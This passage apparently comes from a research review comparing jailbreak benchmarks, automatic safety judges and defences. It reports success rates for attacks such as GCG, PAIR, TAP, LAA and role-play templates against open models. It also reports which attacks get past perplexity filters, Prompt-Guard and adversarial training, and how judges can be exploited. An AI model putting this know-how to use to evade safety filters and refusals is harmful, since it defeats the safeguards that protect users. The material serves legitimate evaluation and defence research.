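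More recent evidence suggests that tone alone has a small effect on most judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added nine kinds of wrapper text to 600 answers, half of them harmful and half refusals, and gave them to eight judges. Most judges barely changed their verdicts, and purely tonal additions flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts from the vulnerable judges. However, adding wrapper text changes an answer less than retelling it as a story does, and clear refusals are easy to recognise in any tone. The judges disagreed about which target model was safest even without the added text.

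### How well automatic judges match people

Huang, Zhang and colleagues built a judge to deal with this kind of distraction. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, they call the story, the character's chatter and other irrelevant text "jailbreak noise" and try to remove it before the verdict. JailMeter splits an answer into chunks, and a language model selects those that bear on the original request. Further calls to the model score the selection for relevance, $s_{rel}$, and conciseness, $s_{con}$, both from 0 to 1, and combine them as

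$$\text{quality} = s_{rel} - \beta\,(1 - s_{con}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for padding. The selection is revised until the quality stops rising or a limit on rounds is reached. A final call then decides, from the selected text alone, whether the answer understood the request and completed it.

Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing those with refusal phrases. People had labelled 73 of the answers as successes. JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 321 of the 330 answers (97.27%). Applying only the final step to unfiltered answers gave 87.88% agreement, and adding a single round of selection raised that to 90.91%, so the repeated revision accounts for much of the gain.

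A judge that labelled every answer a failed jailbreak would be right on 257 of the 330 answers, so the baseline accuracy on this dataset is 77.88%. One published judge, which combines refusal phrases with Llama Guard, scored exactly that and found none of the 73 successes. The judge of Chu and colleagues found nearly all of them but was right on only 29% of the answers, because it also counted most of the failures as successes. Part of this disagreement with the dataset's labels comes from its definition of success, which includes partial information or a willingness to help.

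*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) independently compared six judges on JailMeter's 330 answers and on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 answers, each labelled by three people. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for all five, in a version without refusals so that it would grade harmful text.

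JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, at 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the JailMeter answers. It breaks a request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that answer each one, scores them, and adds up the scores. StrongREJECT was second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier scored 88.3% on JailbreakQR. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, gives a single overall verdict and did worse. Its accuracy on the JailMeter answers was 85.5%, but only 65% of the answers it labeled successful jailbreaks actually were.

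JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same research group, which may have built similar ideas of success into both. JADES's first place on the other group's data is therefore more persuasive than its result on JailbreakQR. JailMeter did worse than StrongREJECT even on JailMeter's own dataset.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the 97.27% in Huang and colleagues' test. StrongREJECT's accuracy changed in the opposite direction, from 80.89% in Huang's test to 93.0% in Mu's on the same 330 answers. The most obvious difference is the language model applying the rubric, which was GPT-4o mini in Huang's test and the Qwen model in Mu's. A results table that names only "StrongREJECT" as the judge therefore omits a detail that can shift accuracy by 12 points. The same concern applies to Nguyen and colleagues, who used the rubric with a model that nobody had checked against human labels.

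Of the two datasets, only JailbreakQR includes answers to gradient-based attacks: GCG and DSN, a related search that also tries to suppress refusals. It also includes answers to PAIR, the hybrid LAA and prompts from JailbreakChat. The JailMeter answers come from eight attacks, including PAIR, DeepInception and a multi-turn conversation, but none of the eight uses gradient search, so a judge that scores well on JailMeter may still handle suffixes poorly.

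*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers to plain requests and to four attacks: GCG; PAIR; a best-of-N attack, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request; and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search. On a balanced selection of 2,746 answers, four common judges were often close to 50% accurate, the accuracy expected from guessing. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for answers from Gemma 3 27B.

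The difference from Mu's results probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the obvious refusals and left only harmless answers that one judge had misclassified and others were likely to misclassify too. The coin-flip figure therefore describes accuracy on hard cases, not over a whole benchmark. Errors on flagged answers still matter, because those answers are counted as successes. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

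Attacks that use a judge during the search can find prompts that exploit the judge's weaknesses. On Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored 0.64 at separating harmful from harmless answers to GCG's prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.48 on answers to prompts from GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge during its search. This result covers only one judge and one model, but it supports using a different judge for the final verdict than for the search. A panel of judges is only a partial solution, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

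### Correcting a success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula above gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

MLCommons is unusual in publishing the figures needed to try this. Its judge is a series of language-model steps that check for a refusal, decode the answer if necessary, and give two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. Checked against human labels, the judge caught 83.6% of violating answers (its TPR) and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones (its FPR). Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

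On the benchmark itself, the judge flagged 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts. The corrected rate would be

$$\alpha = \frac{18.65 - 37.9}{83.6 - 37.9} \approx -42\%,$$

which is impossible. The observed rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so with these values it has to lie between 37.9% and 83.6%. Even a benchmark without a single violating answer would show 37.9%. The rate for plain requests was 11.08%, and the most successful category of attack reached only 35.7%. The published error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark's own answers.

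This is probably because the human-labelled answers were harder to judge. There were 859 of them, from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models, and a single reviewer labelled all but the first 40. The benchmark used 264 requests and eight models, and presumably produced many plain refusals, which the judge filters out in its first step. The false positive rate is higher when more of the safe answers in a sample are rambling stories that stop short of helping, rather than blunt refusals.

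Nobody can therefore correct the benchmark's rates with the published figures, and the size of the error remains unknown. The estimate is very sensitive to the missing number. If the TPR stayed at 83.6%, the true rate behind the observed 18.65% would be:

| Share of safe answers flagged | True rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 18% | 1.0% |

The judge's errors also affect how attacks rank. An attack that turns blunt refusals into long, ambiguous answers gives the judge more chances to raise false alarms, even if it gets no more harmful help. Maple and colleagues grade each model relative to a reference model, which they expect to cancel some of the shared error, but acknowledge that errors may vary between attacks and models. They also had to leave one attack out of the results because the judge could not handle it properly.

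A tester can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of the answers from the comparison itself, separately for each attack. The sample should include answers that the judge passed and answers that it failed. Suppose the judge passes 30% of an attack's answers. People confirm 70% of the passes they check, and find harmful help in 5% of the failures. The estimated true rate is

$$0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 24.5\%.$$

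*A Coin Flip for Safety* checks only the passes, which here would give 21% and leave out the harmful answers that the judge missed. Those could be a large part of the total for a role-play template. When an attack gets several answers per request, the labellers need to see all the answers to each sampled request, because one overlooked success changes the result for that request.

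## Benchmark results on models with public weights

When a model's weights are public, a tester can run both a gradient search and a hand-written prompt on it directly, and the model stays the same over time, whereas a model behind an API can change. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months. When OpenAI switched versions in February 2024, every attack except PAIR became less effective.

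*JailbreakRadar* is the expanded conference version of a 2024 study by the same team. Three other benchmarks are relevant to the comparison: *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (Maple and colleagues).

| Benchmark | Text requests | Gradient-based attacks | Hand-written prompts | Final answers | Judge |
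|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Three versions of GCG and four other methods, all on the target except one version of GCG | A fixed set of shared templates | One per prompt, averaged over prompts | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GCG, on the target for open models and transferred from Vicuna for OpenAI's | AIM, a popular role-play template | One per request | Llama 3 70B |
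| JailbreakRadar | 160 | GCG and COLD, on the target | AIM and two other popular templates | One per request for most attacks | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 | None with access to the target's weights | Not disclosed | One per attack prompt | A series of language-model steps |

PAIR also collected answers while revising its prompts, up to 90 per request in JailbreakBench and 50 in JailbreakRadar.

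### GCG against shared templates

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, so their success rates could not be compared. They fixed the length of the target model's answers at 512 tokens because they found that length could change a success rate by up to 30% when the judge worked by matching phrases. They also kept a separate set of requests for tuning attacks and supplied a second classifier for attacks that include a success check in their search.

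Half of HarmBench's 400 requests stand alone, a quarter come with a passage of context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. For the first two kinds, the judge counts any clear attempt to help as a success, even if the model writes code that doesn't run. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model's safeguards fail, and provides little information about how useful the help is.

The published averages for each attack cover different sets of models. GCG's average covers 19 open models, while the average for human-written templates covers 29 models, including closed ones. The published figures put GCG 27 percentage points ahead, but on the same 19 models its lead is 20 points. These are the averages on matching models:

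| Attack | Three Llama 2 models | 15 other models | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 33% | 62% | 54% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 14% | 54% | 45% |
| AutoPrompt | 17% | 52% | 44% |
| PEZ, another gradient-based suffix search | 2% | 36% | 29% |
| TAP | 12% | 58% | 51% |
| PAIR | 13% | 52% | 46% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 1% | 65% | 52% |
| Human-written templates | 2% | 42% | 34% |
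| No attack | 2% | 36% | 29% |

The last column includes a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically to resist GCG.

On the Llama 2 chat models, which Meta put through several rounds of manual red teaming and safety training, GCG beat every other kind of attack by about 20 percentage points, and human-written templates did no better than plain requests. Several of the other 15 models had no specific safety training, and plain requests worked on them 36% of the time. On these models, the genetic AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written prompt, did slightly better than GCG.

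Results also vary widely among gradient-based attacks. PEZ and two similar methods averaged 29% to 31% over the 19 models, about the same as no attack. Someone who tested only PEZ would have concluded that gradient-based attacks don't work.

HarmBench averages its figure for templates over the whole set, so it reflects a typical shared template. An attacker who could choose the best one would do better. It is fairer to compare templates with GCG's universal suffixes, since both are reusable texts. The suffixes score 45% and the templates 34%, but GCG optimised the suffixes on the target model itself, while the templates were mostly written for other models.

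GCG also worked on the larger Llama 2 models. It succeeded on 32.5% of requests with the 7-billion-parameter version, 30.0% with the 13-billion version and 37.5% with the 70-billion version. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any of six model families. These within-family comparisons are better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison by Tan and colleagues, who used three unrelated models.

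### Why GCG scored 3% on Llama 2

JailbreakBench appeared about two months after HarmBench. It standardised the requests, the system prompts and the judge, and it published the attack prompts so others could rerun them. It also included the hybrid attack LAA, which HarmBench did not. The GCG search used the original settings.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% |
| AIM template | 90% | 0% |
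| PAIR | 69% | 0% |
| LAA | 89% | 90% |

On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, suffixes transferred from Vicuna scored 47% and 4%, while AIM failed on every request.

LAA needed an average of 25 prompts against Llama 2, compared with 256,000 loss evaluations for GCG. The 25 prompts do not include the work of writing the template or finding the suffix that the search started from.

GCG's 3% is far below the 32.5% it scored on the same model in HarmBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because three successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 8%. Chao and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but their data give only limited support for either.

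In a test on 300 labelled examples, their judge missed 5.5% of the harmful answers, fewer than the HarmBench classifier did. The HarmBench classifier also wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless examples, though many of these were deliberately confusing. On Llama-2-7B, it counted only 0.8% of the answers to plain requests as harmful, so it rarely misclassifies this model's refusals as harmful. More than a quarter of the requests came from HarmBench or a related competition, and success rates were fairly consistent across sources.

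How JailbreakBench set up the model may matter more. In its tests, Llama 2 refused over 60% of the 100 harmless requests included as a check, while Vicuna refused 9%. A cautious system prompt could cause Llama 2's high refusal rate, and would also make the model harder for GCG to jailbreak. JailbreakBench also limited answers to 150 tokens, which could cut off harmful help that came after a long introduction.

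JailbreakBench revised HarmBench's findings by showing that GCG's result on a well-defended model depends heavily on the set-up, and that a hybrid attack could succeed where GCG, PAIR and a popular template all failed. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, because their target models date from 2024 or earlier and they use the 2023 version of GCG, which later versions have outperformed.

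### Seventeen attacks on nine models

In JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. They ran Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with six to eight billion parameters, on their own hardware. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3 through APIs. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, but the model was too large to run on their machines.

The 160 questions cover 16 categories of policy violation. Attacks that revise a prompt could make up to 50 revisions per question. GCG and COLD, which uses gradients to sample a suffix, had 500 search steps, and fixed templates had one attempt. Generation Exploitation, which varies only the sampling settings, sampled 50 answers and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded.

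The judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer did more than reword the question, answered it as the attacker wanted, and contained some of the requested content or a willingness to provide it. In the researchers' own check, the judge matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 answers, but it did far worse on JailMeter's dataset, which leaves out obvious refusals.

The study sorts the attacks into six classes. These are the average success rates, with each attack counting equally within its class:

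| Class | Attacks | Five local models | Four models through APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | AIM and two "developer mode" templates | 38% | 63% |
| Obfuscation | Base64 encoding, Zulu translation, a combined attack, DrAttack | 21% | 51% |
| Heuristic | AutoDAN (genetic), GPTFuzzer, LAA | 69% | 77%, without AutoDAN |
| Feedback | GCG, COLD, PAIR, TAP | 53% | 77%, PAIR and TAP only |
| Fine-tuning | MasterKey, AdvPrompter | 37% | 79%, MasterKey only |
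| Generation settings | Generation Exploitation | 68% | not run |
| No attack | Plain questions | 40% | 45% |

DrAttack splits a question into harmless-looking parts. Methods in the fine-tuning class, such as MasterKey, train a language model to write attacks. MasterKey's code was unavailable, so Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the AIM prompt instead.

Because the feedback class combines two gradient-based attacks with two model-written ones, the individual results on the five local models are more useful:

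| Attack | Vicuna and ChatGLM3 | Three Llama models | All five | Minutes for 160 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66% | 52% | 57% | 2,162 |
| COLD | 50% | 42% | 45% | 578 |
| PAIR | 65% | 45% | 53% | 784 |
| TAP | 75% | 45% | 57% | 850 |
| AIM template | 96% | 4% | 41% | counted as none |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 94% | 53% | 70% | 699 |
| LAA | 97% | 77% | 85% | 686 |
| No attack | 45% | 36% | 40% | none |

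GCG and TAP perform equally well when compared on the same models. TAP leads 65% to 57% in the study's averages because its average also includes the four API models, which GCG couldn't attack directly. AIM succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and ChatGLM3, but on the Llama models it did much worse than asking the question plainly. Chu and colleagues suggest that safety training made the Llama models reject familiar jailbreak text, whatever question accompanies it.

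The many mild questions in the set inflate most of these figures. The results for Llama 3.1 by category allow a stricter comparison. In eight of the 16 categories, including malicious software, physical harm and terrorist content, it answered no more than 10% of the plain questions. On the 80 questions in those categories, the average rates were:

| Attack on Llama 3.1 | All 160 questions | 80 questions it usually refuses |
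|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 50% | 33% |
| GCG | 48% | 31% |
| PAIR | 41% | 26% |
| TAP | 43% | 24% |
| LAA | 55% | 24% |
| AIM template | 0% | 0% |
| No attack | 39% | 4% |

LAA falls from first place to a tie with TAP for fourth. More than half of its remaining successes were on requests to bypass safety filters, a category where it always worked. It never succeeded on malicious software, disinformation or terrorist content. The differences among the top five are too small to rank them reliably on 80 questions, but LAA's overall lead on this model clearly came from questions that needed little or no jailbreaking.

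Chu and colleagues suggest that LAA fails on the most serious topics because it leaves the question in plain words, which may trigger a refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because GCG leaves the question in plain words too and succeeded on 60% of the malicious software questions. Llama 3.1 may also have learned to recognise LAA's template.

JailbreakRadar also tested prompts developed on Vicuna on the other models. On ChatGLM3 and the three Llama models, the GCG suffixes had an average success rate of 32%, below the 37% for plain questions. HarmBench's transferred suffixes did better, averaging 51% compared with 35% for plain requests on the 16 open models that were neither source models nor trained against GCG. HarmBench optimised those suffixes on four source models and many requests at once, whereas JailbreakRadar made a separate suffix for each question on Vicuna alone.

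### Time and tokens

GCG was by far the slowest attack in JailbreakRadar. It took about 36 hours for the 160 questions, or 13.5 minutes per question, on a server with two A100 processors. PAIR took about five minutes per question. These figures support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that GCG is inefficient, since it took nearly three times as long as PAIR for a gain of four percentage points.

The times are only a rough guide. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN called commercial models, so their times depend on network traffic, and the comparison leaves out the fees for those calls. AdvPrompter took about 22 hours, nearly all of it for training. The trained model could write prompts for all 160 questions in about 40 minutes. A universal suffix would similarly spread GCG's running time over many questions, but this study ran a separate search for each one.

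Templates cost more to use on a service that charges by the token, because they make prompts longer. The plain questions averaged about 15 tokens, AIM prompts averaged 383, and the three human-written templates together averaged more than 670. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, LAA and MasterKey, which all build on human-written text, averaged over 300. GCG and COLD add only a short suffix, so their prompts were the shortest in the feedback class.

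### Newer models, without access to the weights

Llama 3.1, from 2024, is the newest model attacked directly with GCG in these benchmarks. MLCommons tested more recent models: three smaller ones (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). All eight have public weights, but MLCommons used them as an outside user would, with one prompt, one answer and no access to the weights.

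Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests for each of 11 types of harm. They looked for requests that most of 12 screening models handled safely but at least two did not. Each model received the plain requests and versions transformed by the attacks. The results cover 11 of the 12 attacks the researchers implemented.

The main measure is the resilience gap, the drop in a model's rate of safe answers when it is under attack:

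$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that the judge considers safe. Across the eight models, it fell by 7.57 percentage points, from 88.92% to 81.35%.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so given the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. These models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have missed harmful content in unusual formats. Maple and colleagues' results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

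The gap also depends on how often a model refuses plain requests. For violent crimes, the attack raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.56% to 16.67%, a gap of 15.11 points. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, a gap of −2.64 points. The rates under attack are nearly the same, so most of the difference between the gaps comes from the plain requests. A small gap can therefore mean strong safeguards or weak ones, and has to be read alongside the rate for plain requests.

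Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules and two kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests. The judge's false alarms may account for part of the difference.

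These figures do not rank gradient-based attacks run on the target model. MLCommons keeps its attack list secret so that developers can't train their models on it, which means outsiders can't tell whether it includes any GCG suffixes. Any that it does include were developed on other models. The benchmark includes attacks that refine a prompt by repeatedly querying a model, but Maple and colleagues tried not to test any model used this way. They later found one overlap, because an attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts.

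### Where the benchmarks agree and conflict

The hand-written attacks in all four benchmarks are fixed texts that no person can revise after a refusal. In the three older benchmarks, these texts were already public and widely shared. The results are therefore better evidence of how well old templates work than of what skilled human attackers can do. GCG clearly outperforms those templates on the Llama models but often does worse than them on Vicuna. Its advantage over model-written attacks is smaller and less consistent.

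| Comparison | Results | Differences in procedure that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | Agree: 87% on HarmBench's ordinary requests (13B), 80% in JailbreakBench (13B), 87% in JailbreakRadar (7B) | Little to explain |
| GCG on Llama 2 7B | Conflict: 32.5% in HarmBench, 3% in JailbreakBench, 56% in JailbreakRadar | JailbreakBench's cautious set-up and short answers; JailbreakRadar's mild questions, 31% of which worked without an attack |
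| Templates on Vicuna | Conflict: 40% in HarmBench (13B), 90% in JailbreakBench (13B), 99% in JailbreakRadar (7B) | HarmBench averages a whole set of templates; the other figures are for AIM |
| Templates on Llama 2 7B | Agree that they mostly fail: 0.8%, 0% and 13% | JailbreakRadar's mild questions |
| GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 7B | Agree on the order, not the margin: 32.5% to 9.3%, 3% to 0%, 56% to 48% | Mild questions narrow the gap; the model writing PAIR's prompts also differed |
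| LAA and GCG on Llama 2 7B | Agree: LAA leads 90% to 3% in JailbreakBench and 88% to 56% in JailbreakRadar | LAA starts from a tuned template and a ready-made suffix |
| Transferred GCG suffixes on open models | Conflict: better than plain requests in HarmBench, worse in JailbreakRadar | Four source models and many requests, against one source model and one question |
| Templates on newer models | Conflict: the strongest category in MLCommons, at 35.7%, but AIM scored 0% on Llama 3 and 3.1 | MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on development models; JailbreakRadar reused popular templates unchanged; the targets and judges also differ |

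## How filters and defensive training change the ranking

Most of these benchmarks sent every prompt to a bare model. Companies usually put filters around their public models, and some developers also train models to resist particular attacks. Either defence can change which attack succeeds most often. Suppose a suffix attack succeeds on 60% of requests against a bare model and a role-play template on 40%. If a filter stops nine in ten of the successful suffix prompts but only one in ten of the successful template prompts, the suffix attack's success rate falls to 6% and the template's to 36%.

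### What a perplexity filter measures

Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the usual formula for a text of $t$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right].$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with one whose probability is 1/10,000 lowers the product to 1/160,000 and raises the perplexity to 20.

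Perplexity depends on wording and does not measure harm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small older model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" in the first sentence gives 1,045, so the typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

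GCG doesn't optimize for readability, so its suffixes tend to be extremely improbable as text. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B, and nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. Their 79 hand-written jailbreaks had perplexities about as low as those of ordinary prompts. They then trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. In the test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks, not counting ten prompts in which the search had not yet changed its starting text. It caught none of the 23 hand-written attacks.

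Perplexity filters also flag harmless prompts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. At most 1% of GCG prompts got through on any of five models, but the filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average. A version that checks each run of ten tokens flagged 8.9%. At the lower rate, a service receiving a million ordinary prompts and 100 GCG attacks a day would flag about 63,000 harmless prompts to catch the 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting one in ten ordinary prompts untenable, and suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

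Short phrases have high perplexity if they contain code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. Some ordinary prompts that Alon and Kamfonas tested had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Adding prompt length to the classifier helped because many of these ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a whole request and a suffix.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same split for a different threat. Google's perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter needs little extra computation because a model already calculates the token probabilities used to measure perplexity.

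A perplexity filter that stops GCG doesn't necessarily stop other automated searches. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes and 23 for suffixes from a different search. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* held all its attacks to the same perplexity limit. The limit stopped the original GCG, but searches adapted to the limit still did better than readable attacks. A low score for GCG behind a perplexity filter therefore applies to the original 2023 method and is weak evidence about gradient-based attacks in general.

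### Sixteen attacks against eight defences

In JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues also tested 16 of their 17 attacks against eight defences, which look for different things:

- The perplexity filter uses GPT-2, with a threshold slightly above the highest score among the study's own 160 questions.
- Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, looks for text that resembles known attacks.
- Three generations of Llama Guard, also from Meta, and OpenAI's moderation service look for harmful content.
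- Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and has a safety filter examine what is left.
- The self-reminder is a system prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly, and it blocks nothing itself.

These are the average success rates for each class, with the classes split where their members behaved differently:

| Class and attack | No defence | Perplexity | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
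|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based: three popular templates | 49% | 49% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Heuristic: AutoDAN (genetic), GPTFuzzer, LAA | 72% | 72% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning: MasterKey | 56% | 56% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning: AdvPrompter | 34% | 34% | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| Feedback: GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| Feedback: COLD | 45% | 45% | 39% | 25% | 17% |
| Feedback: PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
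| Feedback: TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| Obfuscation: Base64, Zulu, a combined attack | 25% | 16% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| Obfuscation: DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

The averages for Genetic AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, GCG and COLD cover the five local models, and those for the other attacks cover all nine models, so small differences between rows mean little.

Whether GCG or the templates do better depends on the filter. The templates lead 49% to 9% with the perplexity filter, because it doesn't stop any of them, but GCG leads 12% to 0% with Prompt-Guard. COLD also uses gradients, but all its prompts passed the perplexity filter and 87% passed Prompt-Guard.

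Prompt-Guard cut the average success rate of the hybrid attack LAA across the nine models from 87% to 0%. Without Prompt-Guard, LAA had succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3. The other attacks built on human-written text fell to 0% or 1%. Chu and colleagues explain that these attacks start from a small set of texts, so their prompts resemble one another and differ from ordinary prompts. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each request, and 85% to 90% of their prompts got past Prompt-Guard.

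This explanation fits the pattern, but the filter may also have been trained on some of these texts. The popular templates were public before Meta released Prompt-Guard in 2024, and its training data was a large collection of attacks. The zeros on well-known text therefore don't show how the filter would handle new prompts.

The perplexity filter let through 20% of GCG prompts, compared with at most 1% in the test by Jain and colleagues, probably because the thresholds differed. It also blocked 86% of the Zulu prompts, which were plain translations with no suffix, so it would presumably block many harmless questions in Zulu too.

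The weakest defences barely changed the ranking. The self-reminder lowered each attack's success rate by three to nine percentage points, and the moderation service by at most eight.

With all eight defences running, DrAttack has the highest success rate, at 36%, followed by TAP, COLD and PAIR. No other attack exceeds 6%. Chu and colleagues recommend giving heuristic attacks lower priority in research because defences stop them easily. That is reasonable for research on defended systems, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off.

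Chu and colleagues do not report how many ordinary prompts the defences wrongly block. If each of the seven filters wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, independently of the others, together they would flag about 30%. The set's many mild questions may also inflate the attack success rates. The 16% to 19% that PAIR and TAP kept could come largely from questions that a harm filter had little reason to block. Results by category would show whether they do, but the study gives only overall averages for the defended models.

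Filters can also check the model's answer, where a strange-looking prompt no longer helps detect an attack. *Logit-Gap Steering* used Llama Guard 3 to filter the answers of 13 models under three suffix attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 8.5%, and the other two attacks' rates fell from 54.4% to 6.1% and from 76.9% to 17.5%. The drop was large for both readable and unreadable suffixes. However, none of the three attacks was hand-crafted. Role-play could still have an advantage against output filters, since some safety classifiers miss more harmful content when it is written as a story.

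### Training a model against GCG

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to refuse the attacks that work. Jain and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of harmful prompts and had little success. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept updating the attacks as the model changed, a method they published with HarmBench in 2024 as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

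Running GCG from scratch for every training example would have been far too slow, as one prompt took about 20 minutes on an A100. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes and improved them gradually. Each of the 500 training steps went as follows:

1. Pick eight requests from the pool and run five GCG steps on their suffixes against the current model.
2. Compute an "away" loss, which is high when the model is likely to begin with the agreeable opening that GCG wants.
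3. Compute a "toward" loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give a fixed refusal.
4. Add the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, so that the model stays useful, and update the model to reduce the total.

After every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. If $t$ is the agreeable opening and $x$ the attacked prompt, the two new losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

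The away loss is about 2.3 when the agreeable opening has a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 when the probability is 1%. GCG's own loss falls as this probability rises, so the training directly counteracts the search.

GCG had a 5.9% success rate against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with around 30% against the Llama 2 chat models, which had been the most resistant. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the new model. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without this training.

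R2D2 improved resistance to every attack in HarmBench compared with Zephyr, a similar model without the defence. But it helped less against three attacks that don't resemble GCG: PAIR, TAP and a method that has a language model write prompts from examples. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested R2D2 with a hand-written template and a random search, and succeeded on all 50 of their requests. The best earlier result they cite was 61%, on different requests. That was already ten times GCG's rate on this model, so anyone who judged R2D2 by GCG alone would have badly overestimated its safety. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes a similar result for newer Llama models, which resisted GCG but not a template with random search.

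Given the R2D2 result, a low GCG score on any model may mean that the model refuses reliably, or only that its training has made one kind of opening hard to produce. An attack that doesn't rely on that opening can help tell the two apart.
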